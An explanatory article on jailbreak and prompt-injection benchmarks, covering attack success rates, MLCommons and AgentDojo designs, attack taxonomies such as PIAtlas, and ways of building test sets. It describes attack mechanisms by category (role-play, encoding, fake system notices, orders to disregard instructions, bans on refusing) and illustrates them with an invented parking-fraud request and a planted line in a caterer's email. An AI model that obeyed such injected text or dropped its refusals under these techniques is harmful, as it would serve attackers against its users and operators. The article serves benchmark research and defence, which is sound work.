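# Jailbreak and prompt-injection benchmarks: building them from attack taxonomies, reading their success rates and releasing their attacks

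## What are jailbreaks, prompt injections and attack benchmarks?

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce content it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is text from an attacker that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Developers and researchers test models against both with attack benchmarks, collections of test cases with a rule for deciding which attacks worked. The main result is usually an attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which the attack succeeded.

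Jailbreaks and prompt injections both reach the model as ordinary text. A chatbot or email assistant gives its model a single stream of text containing the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, and any documents, web pages or tool results the task requires. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data in that stream. Prompt injection exploits this weakness, while jailbreaks target the model's trained refusals.

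### Two attacks that overlap

In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works. An attack can be either one without being the other.

Suppose a shop's system prompt restricts its support bot to discussing the shop's own products, and a customer sends a message that gets the bot to recommend a competitor's kettle. This is a prompt injection rather than a jailbreak, because the message overrides only the shop's instructions. The model isn't trained to refuse kettle recommendations, and it would give one on request in a different application.

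Now take a bare model, with no system prompt and no application around it. Somebody wraps a forbidden request in a sentimental story and talks the model out of its refusal. There was no operator's instruction to override, so this is a jailbreak and not an injection. (The two can also coincide: a message to the support bot might set aside the shop's instructions and extract forbidden content in one go.)

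Not everyone uses the words this way. Willison (2024), the blogger who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. According to Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a vendor's blog post, two standard references in computer security, the OWASP list of risks for language-model applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks, both classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. The narrower usage is better for reading benchmarks, although there is some logic to grouping the two, since both work through crafted input. A model could refuse every dangerous request from its users and still obey a stranger's instruction in an email, and a jailbreak score would not reveal this problem.

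That email is an example of indirect injection, where the attacker's text arrives through material the model reads. The kettle case was direct injection, because the text came through the user's message. In a direct injection the user attacks the operator, but in an indirect one the user is the victim of a third party and may never see the attacker's text.

Indirect injection is also harder to test for, because the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate instruction, depending on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a line telling the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. An agent asked to summarise the document should treat that line as content and not send the report, but an agent asked to carry out the document's instructions should send it. Each case in an injection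 benchmark therefore has to specify the user's task and the system as well as the suspicious sentence, whereas a jailbreak case may need only a request and a model.

### One request through a benchmark

Most jailbreak benchmarks have the same parts: seed prompts, attacks, target systems, a judge and a score. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit recent account of these parts. It reports on a test that MLCommons, an industry consortium, ran on eight openly downloadable models. An invented request will show how the parts fit together: "Write a fake parking notice that will trick drivers into paying me a fine."

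This is the seed prompt, the plain harmful request before anyone applies an attack to it. The tester sends it unaltered to the target system, which is the model or application being tested (MLCommons calls this the "system under test"). In this example, the model declines, and the judge labels the response safe. The judge may be a keyword rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a person.

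The tester then puts the same request into an attack template, a reusable wording that accepts any request. Here the template is a role-play frame, so the parking notice now appears as part of a story. The tester submits the result in a fresh conversation with the same settings. If the model now writes the notice in full, with an amount and a place to pay, the judge records a violation. The purpose of the request is the same in both runs, so the template probably caused the different result.

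Without the plain run, we would blame the attack for failures it didn't cause, since some models would have written the parking notice for anyone who asked. MLCommons therefore reports a Resilience Gap, which is the rate of safe responses to plain requests minus the rate under attack. In the v1.0 run, Maple and colleagues found violations in 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The second figure alone would overstate the effect of the attacks, because the violation rate was more than half as high without them.

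Injection benchmarks arrange the parts differently. AgentDojo simulates four working environments (an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank) and gives an AI agent tools to act in them. A test case pairs a user task, such as paying a bill, with an injection task, such as sending money to the attacker, and the attack text sits somewhere the agent will plausibly read it. The pairing explains how a modest amount of writing produced a fairly large benchmark:

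| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The judge here is ordinary code that inspects the environment afterwards to check, for example, whether money was transferred or an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. They also record whether the agent finished the user's task, since an agent that did nothing would get a perfect security score.

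### Hazard, mechanism and the simple success rate

The parking notice has two labels that are easy to confuse. Its hazard, the kind of harm requested, is non-violent crime. Its attack mechanism, the way the attack changes the model's behaviour, is role-play. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) treats these as independent dimensions, since a technique can be paired with many harms, and vice versa. The same role-play could be used to request hate speech or someone's private data, and the parking request could be encoded instead.

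A benchmark can therefore cover many kinds of harmful request but few attack mechanisms, or the reverse. A thousand harmful requests in a single template test only one mechanism. The v1.0 results suggest that the choice of mechanism has a large effect on the success rate. Averaged over the target systems, Maple and colleagues found violating responses in 35.7% of cases for role-play and template attacks, and in 12.0% to 14.9% for attacks using encodings or small perturbations of the text. Across the eleven hazards, the rate under attack varied much less, from 14.78% to 22.66%. The absolute figures are uncertain because the automated judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses, and its errors may vary by attack. Still, a report that gave results only by hazard would have hidden the larger variation between attack mechanisms.

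In its simplest form the success rate is a fraction:

ASR = cases the judge counts as successful ÷ cases evaluated

If a tester sends 200 attack prompts, one response each, and the judge marks 46 as successful, the ASR is 23%. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write the same thing more formally. Take a harmful behaviour *y*, an attack method *g* that generates *N* test prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for it, a target model *f*, and a classifier *c* that returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Leaving out their symbol for the length of the response:

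ASR(*y*, *g*, *f*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*)

The notation shows what has to stay the same for two success rates to be comparable. For instance, the classifier *c* is inside the sum, so a different judge can produce a different ASR from the same responses. The number of attempts also has to match, because an attacker who gets ten tries at each request has better odds than one who gets a single try.

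### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

In the walk-through, the tester tried one fixed wording and moved on. A real attacker who was refused would change the wording and try again. Benchmarks differ in how closely they imitate this persistence, and that is probably the most important thing to know about a low score.

MLCommons' v1.0 uses a fixed set of attacks, with no revision or human intervention while the models respond. This makes results comparable, because no system can look worse merely because somebody worked harder to attack it. Some of the attacks in the set are search procedures that query a model repeatedly until they find a prompt that works on it. MLCommons runs the search on one model, freezes the resulting prompts and sends them to others, so the tested systems face attacks adapted to a different model. Its rules exclude the first model from the test, since the prompts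 would fit that model's particular weaknesses, but it found one breach of this rule after the run.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) argue in *JailbreakBench* that attacks transferred from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate against a defence, and that a proper test tailors the attack to the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues make a similar criticism of fixed sets of injections, because it is very easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack but is still not robust. They designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add attacks aimed at whatever defence they were testing.

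One compromise is to run a collection of attacks and count a case as broken if any of them succeeds. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, across two families of attack and three open models, the share of requests broken by at least one variant was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share broken by the best single variant. The gap arose because different variants broke different requests. It is large, though the sample of attacks and models is small. A list of variants is still weaker than an attacker who learns from each refusal.

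Public competitions come closer to that attacker. Damianakis and Psounis collected the submissions to two of them and found that only about 2% of the distinct entries achieved their objective. A contestant who can keep submitting may still succeed eventually at that rate, even though 2% on a fixed benchmark would look like a strong defence. In one of the competitions, LLMail-Inject, the attackers also favoured mechanisms that curated benchmarks undersample, so adding more test cases of the usual kinds would not have made those benchmarks representative of the attacks.

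A high ASR from a fixed set of attacks is good evidence that a system is weak, if the judge is sound. A low ASR means only that these attacks mostly failed, and a persistent person might still find others that work.

### From AdvBench to taxonomies

In 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions, and searched for single pieces of attack text that would work across many of the instructions. By early 2024, Mazeika and colleagues had counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups whose results were essentially incomparable. In response they built HarmBench, which tested 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences through one procedure with 510 harmful behaviours. JailbreakBench, released the same year, used only 100 behaviours, nearly half of them from earlier datasets, and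 added a public archive of attack prompts. AgentDojo extended testing to agents with tools and has kept growing; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts it at over 900 task combinations. Attention has since moved to which attacks belong in a benchmark. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted jailbreak techniques by mechanism and used the scheme to label a set of multi-turn attack dialogues in Italian. In February 2026, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues produced the taxonomy behind MLCommons' v1.0 in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. They argued that without a taxonomy, outsiders can't tell why a benchmark includes some attacks and omits others. *JailBound* (2026) generates its 26,554 cases automatically from a taxonomy.

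### Why the attacks themselves are in dispute

If a developer reports that its new model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 5%, readers need to know whether the attacks were strong and recent, and whether the judge scored the responses sensibly. A summary of the evaluation helps a little, but checking these things properly requires the prompts. Chao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many jailbreak results were impossible to reproduce, in part because researchers withheld their prompts.

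Maple and colleagues withhold the exact prompts, templates and code of MLCommons's v1.0 benchmark from the public and reserve them for authorised reviewers. Publication could make misuse easier, and it would make it harder to establish that the next model hadn't trained on the test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers consistently find ways around the safeguards of leading models and have no safe, reliable channel for telling the companies. Some benchmark prompts may therefore still work on products in daily use. The sceptic needs the prompts to check the 5%, but publishing them would also give them to the person who wanted the parking notice.

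## How are attacks sorted into taxonomies?

Two testers can both report that a model resists role-play attacks and still have tested different things, because only one of them counts fictional settings as role-play. A taxonomy fixes the categories and gives rules for applying them. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and label schemes for jailbreaks and prompt injections, and no two divided up the wording of attacks in the same way; one listed 29 techniques, for example, and another listed five.

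Taxonomies differ partly because people sort attacks for different purposes. Someone who keeps a company's risk register needs to know what damage an attack could do, so categories like "data leakage" suit them. Maple and colleagues argue that such categories are too coarse for a benchmark, since encoded requests and role-play can both fall under "policy evasion".

Three taxonomies from 2026 sort attacks by criteria other than harm. MLCommons' Jailbreak 0.7 sorts jailbreaks by mechanism. PIAtlas, the taxonomy in Damianakis and Psounis's survey, sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text. The "Nine Dimensions" of Chang and colleagues describe an injection together with the user's task and the system that reads the injection.

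A harmless example helps to compare them. A user asks an email assistant to summarise a message from an outside caterer about next week's lunches. One line of the message, formatted like a system notice, tells the assistant to play a food critic and add a sentence praising the tomato soup. The assistant writes the summary and praises the soup.

### Jailbreak 0.7: one mechanism for each attack

Jailbreak 0.7 is a tree with 4 families, 8 categories and 17 leaves. It covers jailbreaks that consist of a single message. One question governs every division in the tree: how does the attacker change the prompt to make the model break its safety rules? The topic of the request and the harm it could do play no part. The four families are:

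- Perturbation, where the attacker changes the surface of the request but keeps its meaning, for example by misspelling a sensitive word.
- Encoding abuse, where the attacker puts the request into another representation, such as an encoded string or a data format.
- Overt carriers, where the attacker openly tells the model to drop its rules, or gives it a persona to which the rules supposedly don't apply.
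- Composition and ordering, where the attack depends on how the attacker arranges the pieces of the prompt, such as an innocent context followed by the harmful request.

Maple and colleagues set six requirements for the tree, each meant to prevent a particular failure in a benchmark:

1. The taxonomy covers only the manipulation of a single prompt. If a benchmark also included poisoned training data, a tester couldn't tell whether the prompt or the training caused a failure.
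2. The top level divides attacks by mechanism, so that results show which kind of defence failed.
3. Each prompt goes into exactly one leaf. A prompt that counted in several categories would inflate the benchmark's coverage figures.
4. Each fork in the tree uses a single criterion. If the criterion wandered between intent, format and strategy, new attacks would have no clear place.
5. Every category rests on prompts that somebody can actually run, which rules out vague headings such as "indirect reasoning abuse".
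6. The categories span the major families of attack, since a benchmark made mostly of role-play would miss the attacks behind many real failures.

Maple and colleagues checked eight earlier frameworks against this list, and none met more than three of the six criteria. They wrote the list for their own kind of benchmark, so the low scores count less against the earlier frameworks.

An annotator places an attack by identifying its dominant mechanism and following the taxonomy's tree down to a leaf. If no mechanism clearly dominates, the annotator leaves the attack out of the taxonomy for now. Each fork in the tree has a written sentence giving the single cue that decides which branch to take. Each leaf has a definition, cues for inclusion and exclusion, and at least one standard example. When an attack seemed to fit two leaves, the team first tightened the definitions, and split or merged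 categories only if that failed. They re-sorted the whole collection after each change.

New kinds of attack are supposed to become new leaves of the taxonomy without changing what the existing branches mean. Otherwise, a model's score in a category could improve from one year to the next merely because the category had changed. Maple and colleagues kept the taxonomy unchanged for the v1.0 benchmark.

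Maple and colleagues divide perturbation into "plain" edits, which someone makes by hand for one prompt, and "transfer" edits, which come from automated rewriting or long series of trials and work on many prompts. This division fits awkwardly with their rule that a prompt's category should depend only on what an annotator can observe in it, because a paraphrase written by a person may look exactly like one written by a program. This is a small problem for the benchmark's makers, who know where their own prompts came from, but it would be a larger one for an outsider trying to sort a prompt found on a forum.

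The soup email doesn't fit in this tree because its text reaches the model through an email instead of the user's prompt, and because praising soup breaks no safety rule. If a user instead typed the same fake notice and role-play around a request that the model should refuse, an annotator would probably file the prompt under overt carriers, as role-play. That label would omit the fake system notice, which might have been the part that worked.

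### PIAtlas: the parts of the injected text

Damianakis and Psounis started from a simplified account of what a model does with an instruction it finds in its input. The model has to make out the text, work out who it comes from, and settle how much the instruction counts beside those it already has. Whether it obeys then depends on the reasons on offer and on whether the request suits the role or setting. Last comes the shape of the answer. (The account describes behaviour and makes no claim about what happens inside the network.) Each of these six decisions depends on a different part of the text, and an attacker can change any one part while asking for the same thing. The six parts give PIAtlas its six classes:

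| Class | What the attacker changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | A plain command; an order to disregard earlier instructions |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Text laid out like a system message or a tool's result |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | Encoding; translation; splitting into fragments |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim of authority; urgency; flattery or pity |
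| Scenario framing | The situation | A persona; a game; a fictional world |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | A required opening; a ban on refusing |

The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Social engineering, for instance, is divided into techniques by the principle of persuasion involved. The taxonomy doesn't cover how the text reached the model, what the attacker wants or how the attacker found the wording. The same sentence therefore gets the same labels in an email, on a web page or in a user's message. A prompt from an automated search is labelled by its appearance, which avoids the problem of the handmade paraphrase.

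An annotator labels the shortest stretch of text that changes one of the six parts, and an attack gets the labels of all its pieces. The tests come in a fixed order. Obfuscation is first because hidden text must be decoded before the other tests can apply. Instruction manipulation is last. Every injection contains an instruction, so even a bare command passes that test, and text that fits no other label still gets this one.

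Much of the work of sorting attacks is deciding where one class ends and another begins. Social engineering includes claiming authority in ordinary prose, pretending to be somebody's boss, and arguing the model out of a refusal. An attack belongs to a different class if it claims authority through a fake system tag (structural spoofing), gives the model a persona (scenario framing), or simply forbids the model to refuse (output coercion). Obfuscation includes characters that are invisible to people but present in the model's input. It excludes text hidden only by the way a page displays it, because the model receives that text in its normal form.

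The soup email gets three labels: structural spoofing for the layout of the notice, scenario framing for the food critic, and instruction manipulation for the order to add a sentence. No label covers the caterer, the summary the user asked for, or the use of email to deliver the text. Damianakis and Psounis keep delivery details separately in their dataset.

### Nine Dimensions: the text in its setting

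Chang and colleagues classify the whole session: the injected instruction, the user's authorised task, and relevant facts about the system, such as its tools, memory and policy on which sources to trust. They ask nine questions about each session, each with two possible answers. The last column gives the answers for the soup email, assuming the assistant treats outside senders as untrusted and displays the line to the user.

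| Dimension | The two categories | Soup email |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted source | Untrusted |
| Fragmentation | One payload or several | One |
| Presentation visibility | Visible to the user or hidden | Visible |
| Instruction interpretability | Readable directly, or only after decoding or translation | Directly |
| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | Unconditional |
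| Agent state modification | Leaves the agent itself alone or modifies it | Leaves it alone |
| Topic relation | Off the user's topic or on it | On topic |
| Intended effect | Changes the agent's choice of tools or only the content | Content only |
| Original-task completion | Disrupts the user's task or preserves it | Preserves it |

A property was included in the table only if no other dimension could fully express it and a change of category would affect which defences work. The second criterion is why a permanent change to the agent has its own row. Chang and colleagues discuss an attack on an assistant with long-term memory. Some defences limit what text from untrusted sources can make the assistant do. But if an injection gets a malicious rule into the assistant's memory, the rule may return in a later session as trusted guidance, and a defence that checks only where text came from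 could let it through. Such a system also needs controls on what enters its memory.

Two of the nine answers can change even if the email's text stays the same. The source label would change if the sender were a colleague whose messages the system trusts. The soup would be off topic if the user had asked for a list of train times instead of a summary of the menu.

The dimensions give very little detail about wording. If the attacker dropped the food critic and the fake notice and instead claimed in plain prose to be the user's manager, all nine answers in the table would stay the same, but the PIAtlas labels would change from spoofing and scenario framing to social engineering. If the attacker kept the original wording but used a display trick to hide the line from the user, the PIAtlas labels would stay the same and the visibility dimension would change. Somebody testing an email assistant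 would want both descriptions, because a text filter and a user who checks the screen can fail in different ways.

The three schemes also differ in scope, so none could replace the other two. Nine Dimensions doesn't cover direct injections, in which the user types the attack text. PIAtlas covers them if there is an application's instruction to override, and Jailbreak 0.7 covers them if the aim is to get around a safety rule.

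### One label or several

The strongest argument for giving each attack only one label is that it keeps the arithmetic simple. If each of a thousand prompts has exactly one label, the category counts add up to a thousand, and the overall success rate is the average of the category rates, weighted by category size. This stops working when attacks can have several labels. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen injection benchmarks this way, and the shares of the six classes add up to about 191%.

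The case against single labels is that attackers combine techniques. The median template in those benchmarks had two classes and three techniques, and only 38.3% of the templates had a single class. Obfuscation and output coercion hardly ever occurred alone. Only four of the 252 templates with obfuscation had no other class, as did only three of the 391 with output coercion. An annotator who must choose one label for such an attack may leave out the part that mattered.

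The median of two mechanisms per template somewhat overstates how much a single label would lose. Instruction manipulation appears in 99.2% of the benchmark templates, largely because any command qualifies. The typical template therefore combines an instruction with one other mechanism, which a single-label scheme could record without much loss. Damianakis and Psounis also left out dedicated jailbreak benchmarks, so their median doesn't measure how often the jailbreaks in MLCommons' collection combine mechanisms.

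Their second sample provides stronger evidence. It consists of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, the competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adjust to its defences. About 77% of those templates had three or more classes, compared with about 24% of the benchmark templates. The sample comes from a single competition and over-represents submissions that got the assistant to act, but it suggests that single labels lose the most information on attacks by the people who are trying hardest.

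Labeling a prompt with one technique or with several doesn't show which technique caused a success. Suppose a prompt combines role-play with an encoded request, and the model complies. The success counts toward whichever technique the annotator judged dominant if the prompt has one label, and toward both if it has two. Finding out which technique worked requires running the request again with only the role-play and with only the encoding.

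In the format that 0DIN's *Taxonomies Tab* describes, a vulnerability report can carry one or more sets of labels, each consisting of a broad category, a strategy and a specific technique. Damianakis and Psounis count *Guarding the Guardrails* among the jailbreak taxonomies whose categories may overlap. A benchmark could compromise between single and multiple labels by storing every label and marking one as primary. Each attack would then count only once in the totals, and others could still examine the combinations. The benchmark could also include the attacks with no dominant mechanism, which Jailbreak 0.7 sets aside, although somebody would still have to choose their primary label more or less arbitrarily.

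### Do different annotators choose the same labels?

A taxonomy is of little use for comparing benchmarks if two people sort the same attacks differently. Maple and colleagues treat agreement between independent annotators as a condition of a reproducible benchmark. The rule of one leaf per attack is meant to help, but it only guarantees that each annotator gives a single answer, and two careful people can still disagree about which mechanism dominates.

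Damianakis and Psounis tested the labels that a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, had given to all 8,663 templates in the two samples. The model had also quoted the words behind each label. The first author labelled 300 of the templates without seeing the model's labels or the dataset each template came from. The two sets of labels agreed with a micro-F1 of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques.

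An F1 score combines two questions about the machine's labels. Precision is the share of them that the person also chose, and recall is the share of the person's labels that the machine found. "Micro" means that the calculation pools the labels from all records and categories first. It reduces to a simple fraction:

micro-F1 = 2 × labels in common ÷ (machine's labels + person's labels)

The machine assigned 800 class labels to the 300 templates, and the author assigned 776. The published agreement rates imply that 767 of these labels matched, so the score is 2 × 767 ÷ (800 + 776), or about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

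Leaving out the instruction manipulation class makes little difference to the score, which is then about 0.96 by the same arithmetic. That class could have inflated the score because nearly every template gets its label, which is hard to get wrong.

The score for techniques needs more caution because micro-F1 gives partial credit. A record on which the machine finds three of the author's four techniques still contributes three matches. Only 56% of the records had exactly the same set of techniques in both versions, compared with 87.3% for classes. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.89 for classes and 0.70 for techniques. Damianakis and Psounis therefore base their main findings on classes and warn against relying on the label for a single technique.

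The machine also tended to err by adding labels that the author didn't. It found social engineering in 66.6% of templates in the competition sample, and correcting for the author's judgements lowered this to 59.3%. The same correction lowered the share of competition templates with three or more classes from 77% to about 75%, so the contrast with the benchmarks remains.

The main limitation is that the reference labels come from one person, the first author, who also helped to write the taxonomy. The test is good evidence that a language model can follow that person's reading of the rules but, as Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge, it can't show that two outsiders with only the written rules would agree with each other. They also ran the model twice on 64 records and got a micro-F1 of 0.99 between runs for classes, but a model can make the same mistakes both times. They didn't compare different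 families of models, and nobody outside the company that owns this one can reproduce the labels exactly. They did release every label, quotation and labelling prompt, so others can relabel the 300 records and compare the results.

Chang and colleagues also automated their labelling, using fixed rules for some decisions and a language model for others, and compared the results with human labels. Some of their categories should be easier to check, since a system's policy determines whether a source is trusted. Others depend on a choice the annotator has to state. For example, whether a reviewer can read an instruction directly depends on which languages that reviewer knows.

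### Attacks that nobody has seen yet

Taxonomies usually start from a collection of known attacks. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gathered 17 representative jailbreaks, summarised their features and built a taxonomy from them. Maple and colleagues searched more widely, systematically covering English-language publications from 2015 to 2025 and lists kept by practitioners. They stopped revising their taxonomy tree once every collected attack fitted exactly one leaf, every leaf had a real example, and another round of sorting changed nothing.

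These are sensible rules for deciding when to stop, but they can't certify that the tree is complete. The test uses the same collection that shaped the categories, so success means only that the tree holds the attacks its makers already knew. An attack that works in some new way wouldn't be in the collection, and its absence would leave no trace. A larger collection makes such a gap less likely without ruling it out. (One could guarantee completeness by adding a category called "other", but that would tell testers nothing about what to test, and Maple and colleagues don't allow catch-all categories.)

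The MLCommons team has a procedure for revising its taxonomy. It can add attacks that suddenly become prominent to the collection before an academic paper describes them. If a new attack fits nowhere, the team describes what is new about it, looks for other attacks that use the same trick, and tries out a temporary branch. The team keeps the branch only if it helps explain more than that one attack. MLCommons says it will review the taxonomy periodically as new jailbreaks appear.

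Damianakis and Psounis offer a more ambitious reply. They derived their classes from the six decisions instead of from a list of attacks, so if those are the only decisions that matter, every injection has to work through at least one of them. They then tested the classes against the 1,488 categories in the 44 earlier schemes and found none that required a seventh class. Of those categories, 779 matched at least one class, and the other 709 concerned something PIAtlas leaves out on purpose, such as the attacker's goal.

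That is useful evidence that the six classes cover the attacks described so far, but weaker evidence about future attacks, because the 44 schemes draw on much the same published attacks and have the same gaps. The two researchers also did the matching themselves. They call the result evidence rather than proof, and the six classes a hypothesis that new attacks could refute.

To make refutation possible, they set four conditions for a new class. It must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers, and it must not fit as a technique within an existing class. It must recur in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents, and there must be a distinct kind of defence against it. Two classes would merge if models turned out to handle both in a single decision, or if one class could absorb all the techniques of the other.

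The conditions keep the taxonomy from gaining a new class for every clever prompt, but they somewhat delay the addition of new classes. The labelling rules can also hide a missing class, because any text that fails the other five tests counts as instruction manipulation. An attack that used an unknown mechanism would still receive a label, and no annotator would have to report being unable to classify it. The most likely sign of a missing class would be a prompt labelled as a plain command that succeeded far more often than plain commands normally do.

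## How does a taxonomy become a set of test attacks?

A taxonomy may come with an example or two of each kind of attack, but a benchmark needs hundreds of prompts that testers can actually send. Somebody has to choose the harmful requests, combine them with attacks, and check that each result still makes the intended request and fits the intended category. Benchmark makers have done this in at least four ways:

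| Route | Starting material | Operation | Validity check | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply known attacks | Plain requests and published attacks | Put the requests through the attacks | Screening on several systems, human review, replacement of broken prompts | Matched plain and attacked prompts |
| Cross strategies with requests | A list of strategies and a list of requests | Combine every strategy with every request | A score computed from the text of each prompt | A very large grid of prompts |
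| Rewrite existing cases | Cases from an earlier benchmark | Edit each case to fit requested labels | An automatic labeller | New cases in chosen categories |
| Pool public datasets | Other people's collections | Merge, remove duplicates, relabel | Comparison of some labels with a person's | A corpus for study |

### Applying known attacks to plain requests

MLCommons' v1.0 benchmark started from about 12,000 seed prompts in the public practice set of AILuminate, the consortium's test of how models respond to harmful requests made plainly. Maple and colleagues reduced these to 264, with 24 for each of eleven hazards. (AILuminate has a twelfth category, specialised advice, where a full answer is acceptable if it carries a disclaimer. They left it out because anyone who uses a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers.)

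The selection had four steps:

1. The team sent the prompts to twelve systems, and the benchmark's automated judge labelled the responses.
2. They kept the prompts that had drawn at least two unsafe responses.
3. They ranked those prompts by the number of safe responses and took the top 75 for each hazard.
4. Two reviewers chose 24 of each 75, preferring short, direct, grammatical prompts with a clear harmful aim, since these are easier to transform.

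Steps 2 and 3 deliberately favour opposite kinds of response. Two unsafe responses are some evidence that the request can produce harmful content. Many safe responses mean that most systems recognise the request and decline it, so a jailbreak has a refusal to overcome. With twelve systems, the ideal seed gets ten safe responses and two unsafe ones. The fake parking notice would be a good candidate if ten systems refused to write it and two complied, but a poor one if all twelve complied. Seeds chosen this way aren't a random sample of harmful requests, which affects how far the final scores generalise.

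A prompt could meet the requirement of two unsafe responses through the judge's mistakes alone. The judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses to attacks, though its error rate is probably much lower for plain requests. Even at 5%, with independent errors, a prompt that all twelve systems had handled safely would have about a 12% chance of being wrongly flagged at least twice. The ranking would then put it near the top, since nearly all its responses counted as safe. The reviewers could remove requests that weren't really harmful, but they would have no reason to remove a harmful request that every system had refused. This problem is fairly mild, because such a request is still a reasonable target for a jailbreak.

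MLCommons takes attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions rather than inventing its own, and assigns each one to a leaf of the Jailbreak 0.7 taxonomy. When choosing attacks for v1.0, Maple and colleagues required at least one from each of the taxonomy's eight categories, and they implemented twelve in total. Since each attack belongs to a single leaf, at least five of the seventeen leaves have no attack.

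Published attacks usually have settings that affect how well they work. The team tried the documented settings on about 15 development prompts, roughly one for each hazard, and sent the resulting prompts to three models. People and language-model judges assessed the responses, and the team kept the settings with the highest success rates. The development prompts don't appear in the final test, so nobody could tune an attack to the test requests. Fifteen prompts are enough to reject a setting that hardly ever works, but the choice between two good settings may have been due to chance.

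One of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B, was also among the eight target systems. It had helped to generate the prompts for one of the attacks too, which is the breach of the exclusion rule that the team found after the run. Maple and colleagues put a limit on the damage from that attack. Let *R* be Qwen's rate of violations under attack, averaged over eleven attacks of about equal size, and let *a* be its rate on the affected attack. The average over the other ten is then

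(11*R* − *a*) / 10

This is lower than *R* by (*a* − *R*)/10. Since *a* can't exceed 1, removing the attack could lower Qwen's rate by at most (1 − *R*)/10, or 6 percentage points if *R* were 40%. Maple and colleagues conclude that removing it wouldn't change Qwen's grade.

However, the calculation covers only one attack. The team also used Qwen to compare settings for the other attacks, and removing one attack doesn't undo that. They acknowledge that Qwen's measured Resilience Gap may be too high. For the next release, they plan to check the candidate systems against a list of every model used to make or judge the attacks.

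The last check is on the transformed prompts, because an automatic transformation can fail, for example by losing half of the request. The team replaced invalid or incomplete prompts with valid ones from a different attack in the same category, so that the category didn't lose prompts.

If every attack were applied to every seed, the benchmark would have 12 × 264 = 3,168 attacked prompts, each with a plain version for comparison. MLCommons doesn't publish which attacks it applied to which seeds, so outsiders can't confirm the total. The published results omit one of the twelve attacks because the team found that the judge couldn't assess it properly. That attack was the only one in the category "content framing and deception", so the benchmark covers eight categories but has results for seven.

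### Crossing strategies with requests

Selecting 264 seeds by hand takes time, and a program can produce far more prompts by combining two lists. In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) took 1,152 entries from WildJailbreak, a public collection made largely of jailbreak prompts. They used a language model to identify the tactics in each prompt, such as forceful language or a misleading frame. This gave them 912 strategy sets, most of which combine several tactics. From another public collection, JailBreakV-28K, they kept 125 distinct seed prompts. They then applied every strategy set to every seed:

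912 strategy sets × 125 seed prompts = 114,000 prompts

The paper also gives a total of 115,037, which adds 1,037 of the original WildJailbreak prompts, and one of 114,912, which it doesn't explain. (The last figure happens to equal 912 × 126.)

A grid like this is useful for comparing strategies because each strategy is applied to the same requests, but it doesn't amount to 114,000 independent tests. If the parking notice were one of the seeds, the grid would contain 912 versions of it. A model with a strong tendency to refuse parking-fraud requests might refuse nearly all of them, and the other 911 versions would then add little information about how it handles parking fraud.

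Some statistics make the difference clearer. Treat the seeds and strategies as samples from larger populations, and suppose that success depends partly on the request, partly on the strategy and partly on everything else. The uncertainty in the average success rate then has three parts:

variance of the average = σ²(seeds)/125 + σ²(strategies)/912 + σ²(rest)/114,000

Suppose that success rates differ between seed requests with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The 125 seeds alone then contribute a standard error of 20/√125, or about 1.8 points. Treating all 114,000 prompts as independent would give a standard error of at most 50/√114,000, or about 0.15 points, which is too small by a factor of about twelve. Adding another thousand strategies wouldn't reduce the seeds' contribution, which depends only on the number of seeds.

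The problem is worse within categories. Hossain and colleagues sort their prompts into fourteen categories of cyberattack, such as phishing and malware, which are hazards rather than attack mechanisms. Six language models label each seed, and all the prompts made from that seed inherit the majority label. Each seed yields about 912 prompts, so the category counts are mostly multiples of roughly that number. Four of the six models assigned exactly 912 prompts to backdoor implantation (installing a secret way into a computer), as they would if only one seed belonged to that category. Malware, by contrast, accounted for 302 of the 500 prompts in one evaluation sample.

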